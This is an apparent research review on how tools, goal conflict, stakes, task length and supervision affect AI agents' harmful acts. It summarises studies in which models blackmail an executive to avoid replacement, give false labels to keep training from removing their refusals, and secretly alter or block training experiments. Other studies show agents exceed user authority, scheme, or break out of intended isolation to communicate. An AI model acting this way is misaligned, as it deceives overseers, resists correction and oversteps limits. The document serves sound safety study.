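An agent attempts a violation when it requests a forbidden action, and completes one when the action takes effect. If a safeguard blocks the action, anyone who looks only at the damage will miss the attempt. Yu and colleagues report that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They treat the difference as a measure of how much bad behaviour the blocking suppressed.

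But they measured completed violations in the condition where nothing was blocked, so blocking can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from dividing by the wrong number of runs. There were 50 runs with blocking and 50 without. If Llama tried to break the rules in 41 of each, it made 82 attempts in 100 runs, and all 41 attempts that weren't blocked succeeded.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, have better evidence on attempts. They tested six models that were near the frontier in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly with manipulative requests for protected data such as patient records. Some runs had no safeguard, while in others software blocked forbidden tool calls. No model attempted detectably fewer forbidden calls when the software blocked them, although the study could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 percentage points. Under the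 standard instructions, blocking did reduce the share of runs in which personal data reached the model's answer, by between 6 and 31 percentage points.

One run suggests how a safeguard might encourage attempts. Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. The overall figures contain no evidence that blocking raised the number of attempts, but a company can easily check by logging its agent's attempted actions as well as its completed ones. If the bank rejects a $50,000 payment from the invoice agent, the company loses no money and can still see from the log that the agent tried to make the payment.

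### Reaching a decision and choosing harm

An agent can also rarely act harmfully because it never reaches the point of deciding whether to. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) distinguish this from refusal in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which, as in the well-known blackmail experiments, the model could preserve its goal only by doing the harm. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, and the harms ranged from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these conflicts in several formats.

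For 94 of the conflicts they wrote short fictional scenarios and changed only the form of the answer. When the model described its next action in a sentence, it chose harm 47.8% of the time. When it had to make a tool call, the figure was 73.8%. Both rates are the product of two others:

**rate of harmful acts = chance of reaching a decision × share of decisions that are harmful**

A response counts as a decision if the model either does the harm or refuses and gives up the goal. Escalating the problem to someone else, for example, does not count.

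| Format | Reached a decision | Harmful share of decisions | Harmful acts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes its next action | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| Makes one tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Explores a mailbox with tools | About 16% | About 18% | 2.8% |

The tool call made the model slightly less likely to reach a decision and much more likely to choose harm when it did reach one. This is stronger evidence than the bank experiment, because the model could choose harm in either format. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the tool format also listed five possible calls, while the sentence format left the model to think of an action. Seeing a harmful option on a list may make it easier to pick.

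The mailbox result comes from a series of longer tests with the same 94 conflicts. In the easiest version, the relevant messages were already open and the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to save the goal. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out which action would save the goal, and to 2.8% when it also had to find and read the messages.

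The 2.8% is weak evidence that the model was well behaved, because 84% of the mailbox runs reached no decision, and a more capable model might well get further. Restraint also explains part of the fall, since the model chose harm in only about 18% of the mailbox runs that did reach a decision. But those runs may be unusual, because they are the few in which the model pieced the conflict together. Giving an agent tools can therefore raise the rate of harm by turning an answer into an action, or lower it by leaving more for the agent to discover.

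Jaipersaud and Creager also tested what makes the model choose harm, this time using all 252 conflicts and a one-letter answer. They had the model compare the goals two at a time, and then the harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. The scores combine by addition:

**log-odds of choosing harm ≈ constant + a × goal importance − b × harm severity**

Under this rule, a more important goal multiplies the odds of choosing harm by the same factor, whichever harm it requires. If that factor is four, a 20% chance of choosing harm becomes 50%, and a 50% chance becomes 80%. The rule explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had kept out of the calculation, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm explained little more.

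So even with fixed tools, this model's propensity to do harm varies. If a company raised the stakes of the invoice agent's goal, for example from paying a bill on time to saving the firm from bankruptcy, it would have to revise every figure in the column. The result covers one 2024 model making forced choices, and much of the remaining variation is specific to particular goals and harms.

### Knowing and doing

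In the same study, the model's answers and actions differed when it didn't have to take a position first, but an answer given immediately before an action predicted that action almost perfectly. When the researchers inserted an answer choosing harm and then asked for a tool call, the model made the harmful call about 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so about 3% of the time.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured that gap with three tests built from the same 328 risky episodes. In an episode, an agent might delete files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they matter. In the knowledge test, the model read a short description and said whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it judged the full record of an agent's actions. In the execution test, it took over just before the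 risky step, and another language model simulated its tools.

| Model | Knows the risk | Spots it in a record | Acts safely | Acts safely with safety instructions | Acts safely with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

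The tests exaggerate the gap between the knowledge and identification scores and the execution score. Every episode was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on knowledge and identification. The execution test was harder than ordinary work because the researchers built it from episodes in which an agent had already gone wrong, and only the top safety score counted as a pass.

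The last two columns give more evidence about the cause. General safety instructions tripled Claude's pass rate without changing its tools. The pass rate was higher still with the checker, which was the same model reviewing each proposed action with the help of an abstract summary of the situation. These models had the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it during a task. Failing to use knowledge is a different fault from trying to do harm, and much easier to fix. A second copy of a model can therefore be a useful check, despite the shared errors described in the previous section, because judging an action is a different task from choosing one.

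An agent sometimes refuses a request and performs the forbidden act in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira found that, with instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the runs in which its final answer refused the request, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored only the text after the last tool call, so some of these models may have looked up the records and then declined to hand them over. Looking up patient records in this way is a breach, but a smaller one than passing them on. If the invoice agent sent the money and then apologised, the refusal would not prevent the harm.

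Asking an agent about its intentions is an even weaker test. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to their rules, then broke them under pressure in about 3% to 6% of runs. Their answers did not predict which runs these would be.

One possible cause is that developers have mostly taught models to refuse in words. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested this by training small models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, along with 80 ordinary requests. In some models the refusals carried over to tool calls. Others stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, so they were safer but no longer useful as agents.

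### Separating the tool from the instructions

Experiments that add tools usually change the instructions as well. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools in five open-weight models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call. But the versions with tools also told the model which tools to use, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the change to the tools alone.

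Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closest to separating the two. They kept the harmful request the same and changed the context around it. They first added instructions describing the model as an agent, then made the tools visible but told the model to answer in words, and finally told it to act. The table gives refusal rates for four of their eight open-weight models.

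| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Making tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points compared with ordinary chat, before anyone told the models to use them. Telling the models to act lowered refusals further, but calling them agents made little consistent difference. When tools were present, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but a request had to register as more harmful before a model refused it.

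This is the best evidence so far that tools change the choice itself. But the scoring method changed when tools were added, so some of the drop could come from the measurement. A language model judged the answers in the conditions without tools, while software looked for particular tool calls in the others. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

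### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the bank experiment, the goal-and-harm experiment or the three knowledge tests on a frontier model released in 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira's study doesn't count as a replication because its models always had tools. Two other studies include newer models, but their results support different conclusions.

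*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on when to ask the user's permission. The tasks were harmless, such as tidying a folder, where moving a file to the bin might be fine but permanently deleting it might not. Each model either judged a proposed action or did the task itself with tools. All ten asked less often when they did the task, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But the models doing the task weren't shown the proposed action, so they may not have considered the step that needed permission. In separate tests, three of the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly.

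The counter-evidence comes from requests that are plainly wrong. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary office tools and asked them to do things such as filter out female job applicants. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call that could have carried out a harmful request, in 6,480 attempts each. Gemini also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a smaller comparison, so it wasn't merely failing to use the tools. Other models sometimes refused or raised an ethical objection but made a harmful call anyway. This happened in 8.6% of the cases with a substantive tool call across all the models.

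Together these results suggest that tools have less effect, and perhaps none, when a strong model faces an obvious wrong, and more effect when the limits of its authority are unclear. The invoice agent will seldom receive a request as blatant as excluding women. It is much more likely to have to decide whether a director's hurried email counts as approval for a payment over the limit.

### What a clean test would require

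A clean test would let the model commit the same violation in every condition. Suppose the invoice agent has a $5,000 limit and a request to pay $8,000 today. Without a bank tool, it could fill in a payment form that a clerk will enter exactly as written, and with the tool, it would fill in the same form and submit it itself. The same software could score both forms, and a model without the tool couldn't stay within the limit by pointing out that it has no way to pay.

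The instructions must also stay the same, apart from whatever the researchers were testing. In one group of runs, they would show the model the bank tool but require the written form, as Rodríguez and colleagues did, to separate the effect of seeing a tool from that of using it. In another, they would show an unrelated tool, such as a weather service, to check whether any tool description has the same effect. They would include legitimate $3,000 payments to test whether the model could do the job, and report runs that reached no decision separately from refusals. They would also need several kinds of task, and current models with reasoning switched on.

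Even that would show only whether having a tool matters. Companies more often choose between a few tools and many, or between a weak tool and a powerful one. To test whether the action space changes propensity, researchers would have to keep the form and the request the same and vary what the tool can do. For example, payments could be reversible for a day in some runs and final in others. If the agent broke the limit equally often either way, a company could estimate propensity once for agents with tools and add up the damage separately. If the rate changed, the company would need a new estimate for each set of permissions.

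## Whether harder goals and less supervision raise the rate of harmful acts

Researchers can test whether goals and supervision matter by keeping an agent's tools the same and changing its goal or how closely someone watches it. Many have changed the goal in some way, but few have changed the supervision.

A goal can become harder in several ways, and people often cite evidence about one as if it applied to another. The invoice agent's goal could become harder in any of these ways without the agent getting a new tool.

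| What changes | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Goal conflict | The agent's instructions tell it to protect small suppliers, then the company decides to pay them late |
| Goal importance | A missed payment would bankrupt the firm instead of costing it a $20 fee |
| Goal complexity | The agent manages a year's cash instead of paying one bill |
| Task length | The agent handles 500 simple invoices instead of five |

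An agent can also pursue the same goal more persistently, which is the goal-directedness described in the first section.

### A conflict between the agent and the company

The best-known experiment on goal conflict is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at a simulated company. In the main version, the model's instructions told it to advance American competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was adopting a strategy that conflicted with this goal, that an executive planned to replace the model with another one that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

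The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. Some models still resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have shared their goal, so the threat alone was enough. In a related scenario, some leaked confidential documents because of a goal conflict alone. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone.

The control makes this strong evidence that a conflict or a threat can change what a model tries to do with the same tools. But the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal or itself, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents would blackmail people in real offices. The experiment also doesn't show whether goal complexity matters, because handling the email was no more complicated in the versions that led to blackmail.

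*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar behaviour appeared the first time Anthropic assessed a model family's alignment during training. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Some of that progress may depend on models suspecting that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but it did in about 7% of runs when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation.

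### What models did in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models available by summer 2026. In three of their scenarios the model worked as an agent with tools, and they ran each scenario 20 times per model.

| Simulated job | Harmful act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running an AI training experiment to which the agent has objected | Secretly altering the experiment | 11 of 20 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 for Kimi K2.6, none for ten other models |
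| Helping a founder to close a start-up while he hides a payment to himself | Tampering with company records | From 0 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| Assisting a safety team whose leaders publish a misleading test result | Sending confidential information outside the company | At most 3 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Secret sabotage was rare in all but one model, but open disobedience was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the training experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

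The start-up scenario is the most similar to the invoice agent's work, and in most of its failures the agent was following instructions. In one run, the founder asked GPT-5.5 to delete a line recording a $35,000 transfer to his personal account, and it did. In another, the same model noticed the fraud and used the founder's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop taking actions. The researchers counted both runs as failures because they thought the agent should have refused to help and taken no further action.

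Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined those scenarios against particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it fail.

In their most carefully controlled test, a model without tools read a transcript in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, then labelled the other model "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only a sentence about how the company that made the model, such as Anthropic, would use the labels.

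| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label would train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label would train future models not to refuse that way | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In the second row, the company would use transcripts with the wrong label as examples of what to avoid. The task was equally short and simple in both rows, so the difference comes from the conflict between giving an accurate label and protecting behaviour the model approved of. Models from other companies showed much less of this, but all the transcripts involved refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

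The effect also appeared in agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had to conduct a whole audit and then label the result. It gave the wrong label in all ten runs in which the correct label would have led to training that removed the refusal, and in none of the runs in which the researchers reversed that consequence.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" in the instructions cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable label in about three quarters of cases. A company can notice a refusal much more easily than a false record. If the invoice agent disagreed with a policy of paying small suppliers late, the company would want it to say so without changing the due dates.

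### Stakes, wording and responsibility

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied more features of the agent's situation. They wrote 16 scenarios in coding, health care, cybersecurity and finance. In each, the agent had three tools for a legitimate solution and three for a harmful one, and it had to use one of the six on every turn. In one scenario, a hospital's agent could recommend physiotherapy for a mild knee problem or refer the patient for unnecessary surgery that would earn the hospital more money.

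Across ten models, the share of runs that ended in a harmful act ranged from 22% (GPT-5.1) to 98% (Gemini 3 Flash). The rates are high partly because the instructions were forceful. In the loyalty scenarios, the agent had instructions to put its sponsor's interests first, even if that meant bypassing restrictions.

Wang and colleagues changed one feature at a time for a single model, Qwen3-235B, to see which features affected the rate of harmful acts. In an earlier round of tests, the simulated environment normally blocked harmful actions. In the main round, it normally gave severe warnings but let the actions through. The table shows the change in the harmful rate for both rounds, in percentage points.

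| Change | Main round (baseline 70.3%) | Earlier round (baseline 79.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only mild warnings about harmful actions | +28.4 | +13.8 |
| Goal worded as general helpfulness | −26.1 | −18.0 |
| Agent told that it is responsible | −12.7 | −16.9 |
| Agent told that the user is responsible | +6.6 | +8.5 |
| Low stakes instead of high | +17.9 | −11.3 |
| Agent told to maximise overall welfare | +28.4 | −22.9 |

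The first four changes had effects in the same direction in both rounds, but the effects of the last two reversed, so the study doesn't establish whether higher stakes make an agent more careful. Its high-stakes scenarios also mix threats to a company's survival, which make the goal more important, with threats to patients, which make the harm worse. Jaipersaud and Creager separated the two and found that a more important goal raised the odds of choosing harm, while a more severe harm lowered them.

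The explicit wording told the agent to bypass restrictions when necessary, and the softer wording didn't. The drop under the softer wording may therefore come from removing permission to break the rules, so it doesn't show that vague goals are safer.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues describe the same settings each time, but Qwen3-235B chose harm in 70.3% of runs at the main baseline, 86.4% in the comparison of the ten models, and 90.8% in the earlier round. If repeating a condition can move the rate by 20 points, a single difference of 10 points is weak evidence of an effect. The effect of responsibility is more believable because it recurred, and a company could test it by adding one sentence to its agent's instructions.

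Other evidence suggests that higher stakes don't reliably make agents more cautious. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when the overstep would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it wouldn't. Setting the models to reason for longer made no significant difference overall.

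Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested separately how a long-term goal and pressure affect scheming, which means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. They built each of 400 scenarios around an ordinary task that the agent was meant to be able to finish honestly. Some versions gave the agent a long-term goal, such as making itself hard to remove. Others added pressure, such as a warning that the agent's contract would end if it found nothing. With neither, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while the long-term goal alone raised the rate to 74% for o1 and 81% for Qwen3-8B.

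In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, a threat of replacement could be enough to lead a model to blackmail, even without a conflicting goal. But that threat was immediate and specific, and the model had just read an email that gave it a way to stop the replacement. A general warning about a contract gives a model less to act on. Ruan and colleagues found that pressure often made models reason about scheming without acting on it.

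These scheming rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The tests included only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during development, and a run could count as scheming based on the model's reasoning alone. The long-term goal was also misaligned from the start. An agent told to make itself hard to remove has a goal that differs in content, not just complexity, from that of an agent told to fix a database. The result is therefore about the content of goals, and it doesn't imply that asking the invoice agent to plan a year's payments would make it scheme.

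### Consistent and erratic errors

No experiment described so far made the agent's own task more complex and then counted harmful acts. The nearest evidence concerns errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail at harder tasks do so because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because their behaviour becomes erratic. They had models repeat the same tasks many times and used a standard formula from statistics:

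**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the correct result, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three invoice agents each process the same $100 invoice four times. Error here is the average squared distance from $100.

| Agent | Payments | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
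|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | $110, $110, $110, $110 | $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | $90, $110, $90, $110 | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Mixed | $100, $100, $120, $120 | $110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The consistent and erratic agents make equally large errors but need different remedies. If the company averaged four calculations from each agent, it would pay exactly $100 using the erratic agent but still pay $110 using the consistent one.

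Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the agent improves. If the mixed agent's squared bias fell from 100 to 10 and its variance from 100 to 40, its error would fall from 200 to 50, but its incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer models spent reasoning or acting on a question, the more of their error came from variance.

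Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Length may not be the cause, because incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. A long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has already become incoherent.

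Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

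Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. This affects which risks should grow as goals become more complex. An erratic agent managing a year's cash might pay one supplier twice in March and forget another in June. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal might hold back every disputed payment all year to keep its figures low. The kind of power-seeking Bostrom and others fear requires this consistency, since an agent can't accumulate much power if it keeps changing course.

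When several companies use the same erratic agent, its mistakes will mostly affect them on different days and different invoices, whereas a consistent bias can cause the correlated failures described earlier. Erratic errors are still expensive, and repeating the work helps only if the company compares the answers before it pays.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the argument. They chose tasks with a clear right answer and believe that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on those tasks. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective itself were wrong. Managing a company's cash for a year could easily be such a case. Their results are thus evidence against one route to a consistent wrong goal, in which a model drifts from a good objective, but they don't weaken the argument that complex goals are hard to specify.

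The formula also measures results, not aims. An agent that tried to divert every payment but succeeded half the time would have high variance, even though its aim never changed. Most errors in the study were wrong answers or faulty code, so the study doesn't show how often harder tasks lead to harmful acts.

### Longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to do harm, even if it is no more likely to do harm at any one step. If the chance of breaking a rule is p at each step and the steps are independent, then:

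**chance of at least one violation in n steps = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the invoice agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on each invoice, it has about a 10% chance of breaking one at least once in ten invoices, and a 63% chance in 100. Robots show a similar pattern. *SafeManip* (2026), a set of safety tests for robots that handle objects, found at least one violation in 12% of runs on single-action tasks and 60% on long ones. The longer runs included more contacts and placements that could go wrong, though the robots spent less time in an unsafe state per safety-related event. METR's time horizon doesn't count rule or safety violations like these.

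Length can also change the chance of a violation at a given step. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that overlook a rule the user gave them much earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume the job but doesn't repeat the rule. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

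| | Rule repeated with the task | Rule only in the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

In all five large models in the study, the rate rose only when the agent had to recall the rule from far back in the conversation, and a long conversation made no difference when the user repeated the rule. This is a memory problem that can arise with a very simple goal and no conflict, and it is fairly easy to fix. Shen and colleagues built a system that reminds the agent of relevant rules and checks its actions before they take effect, and with it GPT-5.5 completed no tasks unsafely. The company with the invoice agent could supply the reminder itself by repeating the $5,000 limit with every batch of invoices.

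### Supervision

Most safety tests keep supervision the same, so they can't measure its effect. The most direct exception is a small experiment, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026). It gave agents the same tools in every run and varied how persistent the agent was and how its user behaved.

In each of three tasks, the agent couldn't reach its goal without breaking a written rule. In the first, it had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records that the company had to keep for legal reasons. It could complete the second only by releasing software without the required approval, and the third only by sending a partner a customer list that included people whom the privacy policy excluded. In every task, the agent could instead stop and report the problem.

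To make agents more persistent, the researchers told them to see the task through and reminded them again, up to six times, whenever they tried to stop early. This doubled the violation rate across four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The one commercial model went from no violations to 27.1%. The goal, rules and tools stayed the same, so this is good evidence that goal-directedness matters separately from goal complexity. Companies often write such instructions because persistence helps agents finish long jobs.

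The researchers then kept the extra persistence and added a user who replied whenever the agent finished a step or tried to stop. The figures are for the three open-weight models.

| User | Violations |
|---|---|
| None, without extra persistence | 38.9% |
| None | 68.8% |
| Tells the agent to carry on because they trust it | 65.3% |
| Asks whether the agent is confident in its last action, and why | 41.7% |

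Results with two other users, one silent and one who only said to continue, were between the last two rows or close to them. The rate across all three uncritical users was 53.7%. Having a trusting user was not statistically better than having no user, but a questioning user cancelled most of the effect of the extra persistence.

The questioning user never mentioned the rule or rejected an action, and approved once the agent had answered. Violations therefore fell because the agent attempted fewer of them, not because a person caught its mistakes. In the table in the first section, supervision mostly affected the chance that nobody stops a harmful act. This experiment suggests that it can also lower the chance of an attempt. If a clerk's questions reduced the invoice agent's attempts in the same proportion as violations fell here, from 65.3% to 41.7%, the expected harm would fall from $1,600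 a month to about $1,020, even if the clerk caught the same share of bad payments as before.

Telling models to write down the reason for each decision, with no user involved, also reduced violations, but by less than a questioning user did. In the three models that Lee and colleagues tested this way, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4% with notes, compared with 25.0% with a questioning user. One of the three didn't improve at all, although it wrote the notes every time.

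These users were scripts, so they could keep asking questions without getting tired. Real people do get tired, as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands did. The tasks were also impossible to complete within the rules, whereas most invoices can be processed without breaking any. Impossible tasks do occur, however. Lee and colleagues point out that the evaluation behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face didn't guarantee that every problem had a solution, so some of the agents may have been persisting at something they couldn't do legitimately.

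Merely telling an agent that someone is watching seems to do less. When Ruan and colleagues told models that their actions were monitored but their reasoning wasn't, scheming rose by about five points in each of three closed models, a difference small enough to be chance in any one of them. Telling them that both were monitored made little difference. In the study by Wang and colleagues, harmful acts became more common when agents met with less objection, but the objections came from simulated software, not a supervisor. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people helped agents avoid manipulative web pages but found the work mentally demanding.

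None of these experiments varied the number of steps an agent takes between human checks while keeping its task and tools the same. A company deciding whether the invoice agent should report to a clerk after every five payments or every 50 therefore has no measured harm rates to consult. The evidence doesn't establish that risk rises steadily with autonomy or that autonomy makes no difference. The experiment with the questioning user also suggests that the number of checks could be a misleading measure of supervision, because a clerk who replies "I trust you, keep going" after every payment may prevent little harm.

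## Whether an agent's available actions can be known and limited

Even a company that has listed its invoice agent's tools and passwords may not know everything the agent can do. It needs to distinguish three sets of actions:

- **Permitted:** what the company has authorised the agent to do.
- **Possible:** what the agent is technically able to do.
- **Assumed:** what the people running the agent believe it can do.

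Action-based analysis works best when the three sets of actions are the same. The agent then can't do anything its operators have forbidden or overlooked, though it could still misuse a permitted action, such as by paying a genuine invoice twice. The table shows how the sets might differ.

| Action | Permitted | Possible | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $4,000 invoice after approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
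| Delete old emails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make a $50,000 payment | No | Yes | No |
| Log in to the payroll system | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel a payment sent by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |

The company knows that the agent's mailbox login allows deletion, and relies on the agent to follow instructions. The company wrongly believes that the bank enforces the $5,000 limit, and nobody remembers that the payroll password is in a file on the same server. It also expects the agent to reverse its own mistakes, but the agent can't cancel a payment through the bank connection.

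An overlooked action is especially dangerous because nobody checks for it. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each month that the agent uses the payroll password and causes $300,000 in damage. With nobody watching, that adds $1,500 to the expected harm. The company's table would still show the $1,600 from the first section, but the true total would be $3,100.

### Possible but not permitted

The mailbox is the simplest case, because the company knows about the gap and trusts the agent not to exploit it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tests whether agents deserve that trust. As mentioned in the previous section, agents in this study exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs.

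The researchers defined authority separately for each task by writing down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more specific actions that the instruction didn't authorise. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and let it consult an online forum, but not post from the user's account. An agent exceeded its authority by posting a reply containing sensitive code, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

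The researchers started with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance and health care. The test environment never blocked the unauthorised action and always left an authorised way to finish the task. A simulated user answered questions and refused improper proposals, but never gave a warning unprompted. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort, using three harnesses (the software that runs the model and its tools).

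| Comparison | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Malicious planted instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Asked the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low or high reasoning effort | 17.0% and 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low or high reasoning effort | 16.2% and 19.6% |

Agents overstepped their limits more under ordinary pressure, such as vague instructions or forbidden shortcuts that were easier than the proper route, than under an attacker's instructions. A filter that catches only attacks would therefore miss much of the overstepping. More reasoning reduced overstepping in one model but increased it in another.

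Agents that asked the user first overstepped less, but the study doesn't establish that asking was the cause. In 68% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent made contact only after the first overstep, when it was too late for the user to refuse.

The researchers overstate their result when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. But they may also have missed some overreach, because they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and no run was meant to last more than five minutes. Pochampally points out that the study measures only overreach, so an agent that pestered its user for permission at every step would score well.

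A smaller repeat test is more useful to a company. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration combinations. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. Overstepping must therefore be concentrated in certain combinations, and a company that tests its agent on its own tasks has a fair chance of finding them.

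It can also be hard to say exactly what a user has permitted. In one task, the user asked an AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought it had exceeded its authority, while the AI model that judged the runs classed the extra details as harmless context. Instructions in ordinary language leave cases like this open to interpretation, unlike the precise access rules of conventional software.

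### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Operators can also be wrong about what their agents are able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal service, which didn't keep their activity separate. Some discovered they could use the service to communicate.

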